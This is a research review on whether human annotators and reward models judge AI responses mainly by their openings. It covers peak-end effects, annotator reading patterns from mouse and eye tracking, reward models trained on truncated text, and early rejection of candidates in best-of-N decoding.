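Whether endings dominate also depends on when people are asked. In *First impressions or good endings?*, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024) ran nine studies in which 569 people opened boxes containing objects of different values. All the boxes were worth the same in total, but some had their valuable objects bunched together. Which boxes people preferred depended on where the valuable objects came and on when the researchers asked. Kahneman and colleagues had also suspected that the first moments sometimes dominate a memory.

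People may also need to believe that a moment is the end for it to shape their overall judgment. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier study by Fredrickson in which people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. People's feelings during the last session closely matched their view of the whole relationship if they thought they had finished for good, but not if they expected to meet again.

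Cutting a response down to its opening gives it a new last sentence. A rater who treats that sentence as an ending may give it too much weight, especially if the cut is awkward. Telling raters that the response continues could reduce this problem, although Fredrickson's participants were judging a person they had talked to, not a text.

### Two responses with the same average

An example shows how much the choice of rule can change the verdict. Suppose the four parts of response A score 8, 7, 7 and 3, and those of response B score 5, 6, 6 and 8.

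| How the rater forms a judgment | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part only | 8 | 5 | A |
| Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 (primacy) | 7.0 | 5.8 | A |
| Simple average | 6.25 | 6.25 | Tie |
| Mean of highest and last scores | 5.5 | 8 | B |
| Mean of lowest and last scores | 3 | 6.5 | B |

A's opening scores three points higher than B's. This matches the preference of raters who show a primacy effect, but raters who follow the peak-end rule prefer B. Under that rule, B leads by 2.5 points if the peak is the best moment and by 3.5 if it is the worst, because A's worst part is also its last and so counts twice.

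The result can also depend on how the peak is defined. If A's parts came in the opposite order (3, 7, 7, 8), the mean of the highest and last scores would be 8 for both responses. With the lowest score as the peak, A would get 5.5 and B still 6.5. B's opening would score two points higher than A's.

These scores were chosen to make the rules disagree. Over many responses, how much judging by the best and last parts weakens the first part as a predictor depends on how similar the parts of a response are. Suppose each response has five parts with normally distributed scores, and raters who see the whole response judge it by either the average of all five parts or the average of the best and last. The first part's score then correlates with the rating of the whole as follows.

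| Correlation between parts | First part, if raters average | First part, if raters use peak and end | Last part, if raters use peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Using the worst part as the peak gives the same figures. If the parts of a response are unrelated, the peak-end rule makes the opening nearly useless for predicting how people judge the whole. If the parts are fairly similar, as they may be for tone, the rule reduces the opening's predictive value much less, because a response that begins well will usually also have a good peak and a good ending.

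### Why text may be different

A film or a medical procedure is over by the time people judge it, but a rater can reread a response. If the peak-end rule comes from the limits of memory, rereading should help, because the rater has less need to rely on whatever comes to mind first. Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, found that people's ratings of how pleasant a word list was depended on where a negative item appeared and how easily they could recall it.

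Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. Liersch and McKenzie (2009) point out in *Duration neglect by numbers* that people in the original demonstration of duration neglect were reading lists of someone else's discomfort ratings and had nothing to remember. The neglect disappeared when Liersch and McKenzie presented the episodes as graphs, so the format mattered even when all the information was available. Their result concerns duration, so it doesn't show whether a different layout would also reduce the weight of peaks and endings. Rereading also helps only the raters who do it, and annotators often decide before they reach the end.

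The other difference is that the students watching films reported their own pleasure, while raters judge the quality of a response. Only the students could know how they felt, and each second of a clip was simply more or less pleasant. The parts of a response serve different purposes, so the importance of a flaw depends on where it is. If the last part of response A gives the wrong dose of a medicine, B is the better response, and raters who follow the peak-end rule will correctly prefer it, but only because the error came at the end. If the last part is just a clumsy offer of further help, those raters will mark A down far too much.

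For some tasks, such as proofs, raters should judge a response entirely by its worst part, so giving that part heavy weight is correct. Giving one bad suggestion the same weight in a list of ten restaurants would be a bias.

Duration neglect also means something different for text, because a longer response isn't automatically better in the way that extra pain is automatically worse. An added part can contain something worth knowing, but it also takes time to read. Suppose a response has two useful parts that each score 8, and the model adds a less useful third part that scores 5. The average falls from 8 to 7, and the mean of the best and last scores falls from 8 to 6.5, though the reader may still be better off with the third part.

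### Single turns and whole conversations

Conversations with chatbots offer a closer comparison, because researchers often collect ratings of both single replies and the whole conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways for people to rate chatbots in conversations with six messages from each side. In one method, people chose between two models' replies at every turn. In another, they read two complete conversations and chose the better speaker.

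Choosing turn by turn worked well when the models clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the conversation so far. Comparing whole conversations tended to work best when differences emerged only after several turns or formed a pattern across the conversation, such as the typical length of a reply. Neither method was best in every case. A chatbot that repeats itself may look good in its first reply, so a rating of that reply would miss the repetition regardless of how raters weigh peaks and endings.

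When a system helps users with a specific task, the final turn seems to affect their overall satisfaction more than earlier turns do. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports this for turns in which the system makes a successful suggestion, and notes that earlier studies also found recent interactions more influential. The belief-adjustment model would also predict this if people update their opinion after each turn. But the last turn is often where the user gets or fails to get what they came for, so its influence may reflect that outcome more than its position.

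In the same study, a single bad turn was an unreliable sign that the whole conversation would be unsatisfactory. When a turn was relevant to the user's request, the conversation was satisfactory in 96 percent of cases. When a turn was not relevant, the conversation was still satisfactory in 43 percent. A good turn was therefore a more reliable sign than a bad one, unlike with step labels for mathematics, probably partly because users can repeat or rephrase a request after a bad reply. These figures cover turns at any point in the conversation, so they may not hold for first turns alone.

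Ratings of single turns also depend on who gives them. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) studied search in which a user looks for information by talking to a system. In the study, 51 users brought their own questions to 25 people who played the system and searched the web for answers. Users rated every turn and then the whole conversation, and outside annotators rated both. The annotators' ratings agreed with the users' to some extent but also differed considerably. When the researchers used the annotators' ratings of turns to predict users' overall satisfaction, models that accounted for users' decisions to continue or stop did significantly better than simpler ones.

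Someone who rates openings for a developer is usually an outsider too, and has less information than these users had. The users gave all their ratings after the conversation ended, so they already knew whether an early answer had turned out to be useful. Early and late turns are also harder to compare because the users could stop whenever they wanted. A conversation that began with a complete answer could be short, leaving few later turns to count.

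*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) describes models that predict users' overall ratings of conversations with Amazon's assistant Alexa. The researchers collected 1,042 ratings from new and experienced users. The models' inputs included details of the last turn, statistics covering all the turns, and the average estimated satisfaction per turn. Because the last turn has its own inputs, a model can learn any recency effect, while the average is meant to keep it from relying on the ending alone.

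Averages can also mislead when only a few turns matter. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that scores for whole conversations can dilute the few key turns that determine user satisfaction, and it instead collects users' own feedback on individual turns. If the key turn differs between users, no fixed position in the conversation will reliably predict satisfaction. One person may care most about the first explanation, and another about a correction five turns later.

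## What annotators read when they compare AI responses

Two recent studies tracked people's mouse or eye movements while they judged chatbot responses, and both found that people pay more attention to the beginning than to the end. If an annotator stops reading halfway through, the ending can't affect the rating. Primacy effects and the peak-end rule don't cover this case, because they describe how people weigh material they have already taken in.

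### Reading blurred text

For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, researchers recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each of them three dollars to compare ten pairs of responses. The 1,000 pairs came from a well-known helpfulness preference dataset, and three people judged each pair. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words, so each person had about 3,600 words to read. The researchers instructed them to read both responses carefully.

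The screen blurred all the text except a small area around the mouse pointer, so people had to move the mouse along the lines to read. The researchers counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. They call the share of words counted as read "coverage".

Mouse tracking is a cheap substitute for eye tracking, and earlier experiments found it about as sensitive. But those experiments mostly used one or two sentences, and the method's drawbacks are more serious with longer texts. Some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, and the extra effort may lead people to abandon a response sooner than they normally would. Because text away from the cursor is blurred, they also can't glance ahead to see whether the last paragraph contains a warning or just a polite closing line.

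Annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on. On average, they skipped 21.71 words in the response they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose. The researchers suggest that annotators often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it.

Annotators may also reject a response because they stopped reading it and missed something good in its second half. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38.4 percent of cases, and the rejected one in 25.4 percent. If they were checking a decision they had already made, some of the extra words they read in the chosen response did not influence the choice.

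### How much of a response people read

Mean coverage of the responses was 0.55, but this doesn't mean that people read only the first 55 percent, because readers skip many words even in text they read properly. *One page of text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018) cites earlier findings that proficient readers of English skip about a third of words, including roughly 76 percent of words with one or two letters but only 5 percent of those with nine or ten.

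People often skip words even in very short responses. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they read chatbot responses averaging 58 words. The readers did not look directly at about 51 percent of the words.

The meaning of 0.55 therefore depends on how many words people skip in the text they do read:

| Coverage in the text people read | Share of the response they read, if overall coverage is 0.55 |
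|---|---|
| 1.00 (every word) | 55% |
| 0.67 (typical for proficient readers) | 82% |
| 0.59 (the study's figure for prompts) | 93% |

Coverage of 0.55 would be consistent with reading the whole response, given the laboratory figure of 0.49. The position of the skipped words is better evidence of early stopping than coverage is. The unread part may be fairly small on average.

The two measures also don't match. Responses averaged about 136 words, so coverage of 0.55 leaves around 61 words below the threshold, far more than the 16 to 22 that people skipped. The researchers must have defined skipping more narrowly. An average of 22 skipped words could mean that nearly everyone missed the last sentence, or that a fifth of annotators missed about the last hundred words. The second case would be much worse for a developer who relies on a single annotator per pair.

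Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses, which seems to conflict with the finding that people skip more of them. However, their participants had to rate each response separately before choosing, and the "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, not from the participants' own choices. A reader can also linger over an awkward sentence and then skip the rest.

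### Agreement and coverage

The annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If both options were about equally popular, two annotators chose the same response roughly five times in eight.

Coverage was almost the same for pairs of annotators who agreed (0.58) and pairs who disagreed (0.57). The researchers conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily make the labels worse. But agreement doesn't show that annotators would have made the same choice after reading everything, because two people who both stop after the second paragraph may well agree about those two paragraphs.

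Difficult pairs may also hide a benefit of reading further. Annotators who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315) and switched between the responses more often. If close comparisons make people both read and disagree more, coverage could look unrelated to agreement even if reading further helps with any given pair.

### Longer responses and different layouts

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had Mechanical Turk workers choose topics they wanted to learn about and ask a chatbot at least three questions. The researchers recorded mouse position and, through a webcam, gaze direction about ten times a second. Of the 1,336 questions in the data, 641 received a single response and 695 received two, shown side by side.

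On average, people gave more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. They reached the end of short responses quickly and reread the text. With long responses, they moved through the text more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part.

Part of that difference may come from Chang and colleagues scaling every session to the same length. Each session included time spent rating the response or typing the next question. These tasks take up a larger share of the session when the response is short, so the reading appears to finish earlier.

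A small study of a health chatbot, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), found a similar effect of length. Participants given longer answers more often reported scanning them for relevant information, while those given shorter answers more often read everything. When asked about length, however, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. People may therefore give a response credit for thoroughness without having read all of it. Only 11 people took part in the study with the longer answers.

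When people compared two responses side by side, the side a response was on affected which of its early words they looked at. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response. In the left-hand response, they looked more at the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few lines, and they read it faster.

These averages cover very different reading habits. Some people read steadily to the end, others read up to a point and then returned to earlier text, and some barely read the response at all. The true variation is probably greater, because Chang and colleagues filtered their data by how much text a worker had viewed.

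People were also more likely to prefer the right-hand response the further they read into it. A model that used reading behaviour along with the lengths of the question and responses predicted preferences correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for models that used only the text. As with the skipped words, people may read further because they like a response, or reading further may make them like it more.

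### Whole-response ratings that leave out the ending

If annotators stop reading early, they judge the whole response partly by its opening. This resembles the primacy effect that Gardiner found among essay raters, but it can happen even when people weigh what they read without bias.

Suppose that reading the ending should reverse the choice between two responses in 20 percent of pairs. One group of raters sees only the openings. A second group sees the full responses, but a share s of its members stop where the openings end. If everyone judges correctly what they have read, the two groups' choices match in this proportion of cases:

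agreement = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − s)

| Raters of full responses who stop early | Agreement with ratings of openings | Ratings of full responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 98% | 82% |

As with primacy, ratings of the beginning agree more with ratings of the full response only because the full-response ratings become less accurate. Near-perfect agreement can therefore mean that hardly any annotators read the endings.

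Using separate groups of raters doesn't solve this problem, since people who see full responses can still stop reading early. A third group that rates only the remainders would help, because its members would start with the text the others may have skipped. Developers could also record how far each person reads and compare ratings of the openings with ratings from people who reached the end.

Training a reward model on such labels does little to make its ratings depend on how responses end. The model might score almost as well on a test made of similar labels if it were given only the openings.

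### Stopping when the rest wouldn't matter

Annotators may instead stop reading because they have correctly judged that the rest won't change their minds. If one response answers the question and the other is about something else, reading both to the end wastes time.

Stopping early is safer when one response is well ahead of the other. Suppose one response leads by two points after the openings, and the difference between the endings varies around zero with a standard deviation of one point. The endings will reverse the order in about 2 percent of such pairs, but in 31 percent if the lead is only half a point. A sensible annotator would therefore read further in close comparisons.

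Research on skimming gives this explanation some support. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne analysed the eye movements of people reading under time pressure. These readers directed their attention to the most important information, which improved their memory of the text's meaning. A reader who satisfices, or settles for a result that is good enough, leaves a passage once it stops providing enough new information.

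In the experiments in *Text Skimming*, skimmers spent more time on earlier pages and on text near the top of a page or the start of a paragraph. But in one experiment, skimming had no advantage over reading just the first or second half of every paragraph, so the skimmers were apparently no better at choosing what to read than a fixed rule.

Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, found that people fail to anticipate how quickly they will reach a conclusion. Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the result in 2024. An annotator could therefore intend to weigh two full responses and still settle on one after a few sentences. Settling early doesn't make the conclusion wrong, so this finding is compatible with both explanations.

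Developers could tell the explanations apart by letting one group of annotators read as they normally do and requiring another to read both responses in full before choosing. If the two groups rarely chose differently, stopping early would be harmless for that kind of material.

Even if the choices matched, annotators could still be missing rare but serious errors. To test this, developers could plant the same error early in a response for some annotators and late for others. If annotators found the late error much less often, they would be stopping too soon to catch such errors, even if stopping early was sensible for ordinary comparisons.

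### Planted errors in code review

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment of this kind on code review, in which programmers check each other's changes. In *First Come First Served*, they asked 106 people to review a change spread over five files. The first and last files each contained a different bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for a random part of the group.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
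|---|---|---|
| Missing check for a borderline value | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the first bug is statistically significant. Reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. More than 70 percent of reviewers said position had not affected whether they found the bugs, so asking annotators whether they read to the end may not be a reliable check.

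A bug in the last file matters as much as one in the first, so paying less attention to later files was not a sensible way for the reviewers to save time. But they were looking for faults in a long technical text, and someone choosing the more helpful of two short answers may lose less by stopping early.

The effect of file order on finished software seems modest. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in *Does Order Matter?*. Programmers later fixed bugs involving 56.7 percent of the files listed first and 61.5 percent of those listed thirtieth. Position may not have caused the whole difference, because only large changes have a thirtieth file and the usual alphabetical order may put different kinds of files first and last. Files that received more review comments did not have fewer bugs later.

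### Errors in text that people were shown

People also miss errors in short texts, even when they can read the whole text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI model's step-by-step explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and short description was morally acceptable. Each person answered "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" The researchers had edited most of the explanations to contain one kind of error.

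| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice, perhaps partly because some readers considered them too obvious to mention. They are a particular problem for anyone who stops early, because a reader has to reach the end to know that a response leaves something out.

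Raters can miss an error because they stop reading before it or because they read it without noticing. If 30 percent stop before a made-up detail near the end, and the rest notice it as often as these participants did, only 46 percent of all raters will catch it. The actual figure could be lower, since Park and colleagues asked directly about errors, while annotators usually just choose the better response.

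Participants who missed an error rated their trust in the AI at 3.12 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, almost as high as the 3.23 average among those who read a sound explanation. Those who noticed the error averaged 1.99. People who already distrusted the AI may have looked harder for mistakes, so this difference doesn't prove that noticing an error lowers trust.

The AI's final verdict also affected how people judged the reasoning. Only 4 percent of participants reported an error in a sound explanation when the verdict matched the label in the dataset, compared with 27 percent when it didn't. Raters who see only the opening wouldn't know the verdict, so they might judge the early steps more fairly than people who see the whole response.

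A confident tone lowered the rate of error reports to 40.5 percent, from 50.4 percent with cautious wording. Both rates probably include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because the average for flawed explanations alone was about 58 percent. Confident wording may therefore make people less willing to report any error, real or not.

### Getting raters to read to the end

*Tracing How Annotators Think* proposes asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response, but doesn't test this. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* offers some indirect support. It reviews evidence that skilled readers adjust how thoroughly they read to suit the task and the type of question they expect. The questions would need to vary, or annotators might learn to search for the answer and skip the rest.

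Clearer instructions can change how people read. Strukelj and Niehorster had 60 Swedish speakers read single pages of 146 words in different ways. When told to read thoroughly, people took longer, re-read more and understood more than in normal reading. When asked to look for spelling mistakes, they spread their time evenly over the page but understood less. A developer who only measures whether annotators looked at the last paragraph could mistake this kind of reading for thorough reading. Instructions may also not be enough for paid annotation, since the annotators who skipped the ends of responses had been told to read carefully.

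*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) cites earlier findings that hiding attention checks in the instructions, or limiting how fast questions appear, helps detect and prevent minimal effort by crowdsourcing workers. The paper's own study found minimal effort among only a small portion of long-term workers. Stopping partway through a response seems to be more common, so removing a few careless people probably wouldn't eliminate it.

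Another option is to show how much of the text someone has checked, as Rahman and colleagues recommend for each file in code-review software. Developers could also discard labels from people who read too little, but they would lose some good ones, because an annotator can reasonably reject an irrelevant response after two sentences. The lack of a relationship between coverage and agreement is another reason to be careful about setting a fixed minimum for coverage.

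Telling checkers what to look for may help them find missing steps, although the evidence comes from AI judges. When Park and colleagues replaced a general question about errors with a prompt that described the types of error, the judges' detection rate for missing steps rose from 31 to 79 percent, while their false alarm rate stayed at 20 percent. A prompt that focused on missing steps raised detection to 90 percent, but the judges also reported errors in half of the error-free explanations. Developers who give human raters a similar checklist should include some responses without errors to see whether the raters are finding more mistakes or just reporting more.

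## Scoring the opening of a response with reward models

If annotators form their preferences mostly from the beginning of each response, a reward model should learn those preferences from the beginnings alone. Researchers have tested this by training reward models on responses with the ends cut off. Others have used reward models to score responses that a language model was still writing. Both kinds of experiment show how much an opening reveals about the whole response, but they provide less evidence about how well people would judge a response from its opening, because most of the ratings came from machines.

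### Training on shortened responses

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took large datasets of response pairs, each with a preference label, and cut both responses in a pair to the same percentage of their length. They kept the labels from the full responses and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They then measured how often each reward model picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing would be right about half the time.

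| Training data | Source of the labels | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Described as human | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| RLHFlow | Not stated | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| SHP | People | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Cutting the responses in half barely changed the total for three of the datasets and raised it for the fourth. Cutting them to a quarter of their length lowered the total by 3 to 10 percentage points.

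Accuracy in individual categories changed more than the totals did. With the Skywork data, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 0.81 with full text to 0.73 with half and 0.59 with a third, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 0.70 with full text to 0.81 with 40 percent. A chatbot developer who trained on half-responses could therefore have ended up with a reward model that was considerably less accurate on chat, even though the total stayed the same. Chat accuracy held up much better with the other datasets. With UltraFeedback, for example, it was 0.79 with full text and 0.78 with a third.

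The rise in the RLHFlow total came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.84 when the researchers removed half the text. Qi and colleagues suggest that shortening the text removes noise from the data. Results may also vary a lot from one training run to the next, and the paper gives no margins of error.

The openings predict the preferences of whoever labelled the data. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *InCo-DPO*), so the UltraFeedback result concerns another model's preferences. SHP is the clearest case of human preferences, since people both wrote the answers and chose between them.

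Qi and colleagues added SHP, a dataset of human-written answers, to check whether openings are informative only because language models build on their earlier text. A reward model trained on the first quarter of the answers scored 0.67, only three points below one trained on the full answers. But neither was very accurate, so the endings may have contained useful information that the full-answer model failed to learn.

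The researchers also trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's labels for four qualities. The table shows the models' accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset.

| Text kept | Helpfulness | Honesty | Following instructions | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.855 |
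| 20% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.795 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.705 |

When reward models scored only the first 30 percent of the text, they kept about 93 percent of their accuracy above chance (0.5). With the first 10 percent, they kept 54 percent. Accuracy on following instructions was already much lower when the models saw only the first 20 percent, perhaps because omissions show only at the end.

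Results for truthfulness declined surprisingly little until the last cut. One explanation is that a model's knowledge of the subject is apparent from the start of its response. Another is that GPT-4's truthfulness labels partly reflect a response's general manner, which appears early whether or not the facts are right.

Cutting by percentage also preserves information about the responses' relative length. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, their first tenths have 40 and 20, so the reward model's input still reflects which response was longer. Qi and colleagues list length among the features that can influence judgments of quality. A human rater would often lack this information, for example when shown only the first 100 words of each response.

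### Learning from openings and judging by them

In the RewardBench test, reward models trained on shortened responses scored full ones. The results therefore show that reward models can learn from openings, but not that they can judge a whole response from its opening. Qi and colleagues don't make clear whether they also shortened the test responses for the table of four qualities.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, worked out what a reward model learns when each opening inherits the label of its full response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores satisfy

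1 / (1 + e^(−(r(opening A) − r(opening B)))) = P(full A preferred to full B | both openings)

If responses that begin like A beat responses that begin like B 70 percent of the time, A's opening will score 0.85 points higher than B's. A model trained this way therefore predicts how the whole responses will compare, even when the visible parts of A and B are equally good. The prediction holds only for the writers in the training data.

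Qi and colleagues tested judging by openings in a separate experiment. They used a language model tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Comparing the tuned model with its earlier version gives a score for any text, finished or not:

score = β × log(P(text | tuned model) / P(text | earlier model))

Here β is a constant. A text scores highly if tuning made the model more likely to write it. The researchers cut the responses in Skywork and SHP at various points and checked whether the higher-scoring opening belonged to the preferred response.

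Agreement with the labels was already fairly high for short openings and rose as the openings grew longer. This rise contradicts Qi and colleagues' conclusion that the early tokens are enough to tell which response is better. On the human-written answers, agreement reached about 65 percent at most, so a short opening could predict the labels almost as well as the full text without being a good guide to people's preferences.

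The team also used DPO to train a chatbot on shortened Skywork pairs. GPT-4o then compared its answers with those of a standard model, adjusting for length. The chatbot won 24.9 percent of comparisons after training on full responses, 25.2 percent after training on halves, and 21.1 percent after training on quarters. Before any of this training, it won 21.5 percent.

Openings may predict preferences so well because annotators don't read to the end. This can't explain the UltraFeedback results, because GPT-4 receives the whole response, although it may still give the beginning too much weight. Another possible reason is that the opening determines much of what follows. Qi and colleagues found that their tuned model differed most from its earlier version in the first tokens, and progressively less after that. They regard this as a weakness of current training, which may improve test scores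 by changing how responses begin without bringing the whole response closer to what people value.

### Discarding weak candidates early

Most researchers who score unfinished responses want to save computing power. In best-of-N, a common way to get a better answer, a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so nearly all the computing power goes into responses that the user never sees.

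*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) proposed stopping the weaker responses early. In its example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to a user asking for the best way to hack into someone's bank account, and a reward model scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end.

One response began by saying never to do this because it is illegal. It scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end, the highest final score. Another began by explaining how hackers usually start, and scored −1.88 at 256 tokens and −0.50 at the end. If the researchers had stopped every response with an early score below 2.92, they would have kept the best response and saved about 85.5 percent of the tokens. They could choose that threshold only because they already knew which response would score highest.

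The method proposed for actual use ranks the responses against each other instead. The computer starts a very large number of responses at once. Whenever the computer's memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the program drops a fixed share with the lowest scores, such as the bottom half. The rest continue.

On one processor, this produced responses with scores that best-of-N would need 16 to 32 processors to match. GPT-4-Turbo preferred these responses to the winners of best-of-120 in 66 percent of comparisons on average, compared with 63 percent for the winners of best-of-3,840.

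The hacking example suits early scoring because a response usually refuses or complies in its first sentence. Sun and colleagues expect the link between early and final scores to vary between prompts, and they note that a response may continue unexpectedly.

### Correlations between early and final scores

Wang and colleagues used five responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each UltraFeedback instruction. A reward model's scores for the first 100 tokens of these responses correlated at 0.81 with its scores for the full responses.

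That figure probably overstates the correlation a developer would see when choosing between responses to the same instruction. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so the opening was the whole response and received the same score twice. Wang and colleagues also appear to have pooled the responses to all the instructions, which can raise a correlation just as mixing easy and hard mathematics questions does. If differences between instructions accounted for half the variance in both the early and the final scores, and were the same in both, a pooled correlation of 0.81 would correspond to only 0.62 among responses to the same instruction.

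In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) studied shorter openings by limiting responses to 128 tokens and dividing them into four blocks of 32. On 50 prompts, the correlation between the score so far and the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. They conclude that early scores strongly predict final ones.

The first figure gives little support for that conclusion. If the final score were the sum of four equal, unrelated parts, the first part would correlate with it at 0.50 simply because the final score includes that part. The first three parts together would correlate with it at 0.87. The 0.97 is higher than that, but only a quarter of the response remains at that point. This comparison is rough because a reward model doesn't simply add up the parts of a text. The 128-token limit also means that some of the "final" responses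 may have been unfinished.

Quamar and colleagues also report rank correlations, which are easier to relate to preference labels. The correlation was 0.42 after the first block, which means that the early scores put about 71 percent of pairs in the right order, assuming no ties. After the third block it was 0.84, which corresponds to 92 percent.

The correlation needs to be higher for some decisions than for others. The table shows how often the early scores put two random responses in the right order, and how often a developer who keeps only the responses with the highest early scores, out of 100, keeps the best one. The calculations assume that early and final scores follow a normal distribution.

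| Correlation of early and final scores | Two responses in the right order | Best of 100 survives if 50 remain | Best of 100 survives if 10 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.81 | 80% | over 99% | 86% |

A correlation of 0.51 is good enough for discarding the lower half of candidate responses, because the opening of the best response rarely scores in that half. It is much less useful for choosing between two responses, as an annotator does. The success of early discarding therefore doesn't show that preference labels based on openings would be accurate.

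### An error bound for mathematics

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applied early discarding to mathematics. A language model began several versions of the next step in a solution, and a reward model trained to score steps rated each version after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens. The language model then finished only the highest-rated quarter.

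Scores given after 32 tokens correlated with the scores for the finished steps at about 0.78, and scores given after 64 tokens correlated at above 0.9. These correlations only cover single steps, so they don't show how well the beginning of a solution predicts its final answer.

Cheshmi and colleagues explain the correlations with a simple model in which each token contributes independently to the score. If τ is the number of tokens so far and L the length of the finished step,

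corr(early score, final score) = √(τ / L)

They report that their measurements follow this pattern. But in this model the early tokens carry no information about the later ones, and the correlation arises only because the full step includes the early tokens. To reach a correlation of 0.8, the reward model has to score the first 64 percent of the step. Early discarding can still work, because a version that is ahead so far will probably finish ahead, even if its remaining tokens are no better than average.

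The paper also gives an upper limit on the chance of discarding the best of N candidates:

P(best candidate discarded) ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−Δ² / (4σ²))

Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected early score and any other candidate's, and σ measures the noise. With 16 candidates, the risk is at most 0.2 percent if the gap is 6σ and at most 27 percent if it is 4σ. If the gap is 2σ, the formula gives a limit above 100 percent, so it doesn't restrict the risk.

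The length of the opening affects the limit only through the gap Δ and the noise σ. If each token contributes independently, doubling the number of tokens doubles the gap but multiplies the noise by only 1.41. The limit therefore shrinks exponentially as the opening grows.

The proof assumes that the candidates' expected early scores come in the same order as their expected final scores. This rules out the main case a sceptic would worry about, in which the candidate with the highest expected final score has a low expected early score. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard the best candidate in tasks where the benefits come late, such as creative writing or programming with backtracking.

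They say that early discarding saved computing power without harming performance, but their detailed results are mixed. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems with four candidates.

| Language model | No early discarding | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 55.2% |

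Discarding attempts after 32 tokens lowered both models' accuracy by about six points, despite the correlation of 0.78. With longer openings, Qwen did better than with no discarding. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that removing Qwen's many weak attempts left room to explore better ones.

### Reward models trained only on finished responses

Developers normally train reward models on complete responses, so training doesn't directly control the scores these models give to incomplete ones. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still give any score to an opening.

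Suppose a reward model gives a three-part response a total score of 6. The parts could contribute 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 0 and 6, or 9, −5 and 2. Training compares only the totals of finished responses, so it can't distinguish between them. But the score after the first part would be 2, 0 or 9. In the extreme case, every opening scores zero and the whole score comes from the last token.

The proof shows only what can happen. The correlations above suggest that actual reward models often score openings sensibly, though some of the correlation comes from the overlap between an opening and the full response. The models may manage this because an opening looks much like a short complete response, and their training data contains many of those.

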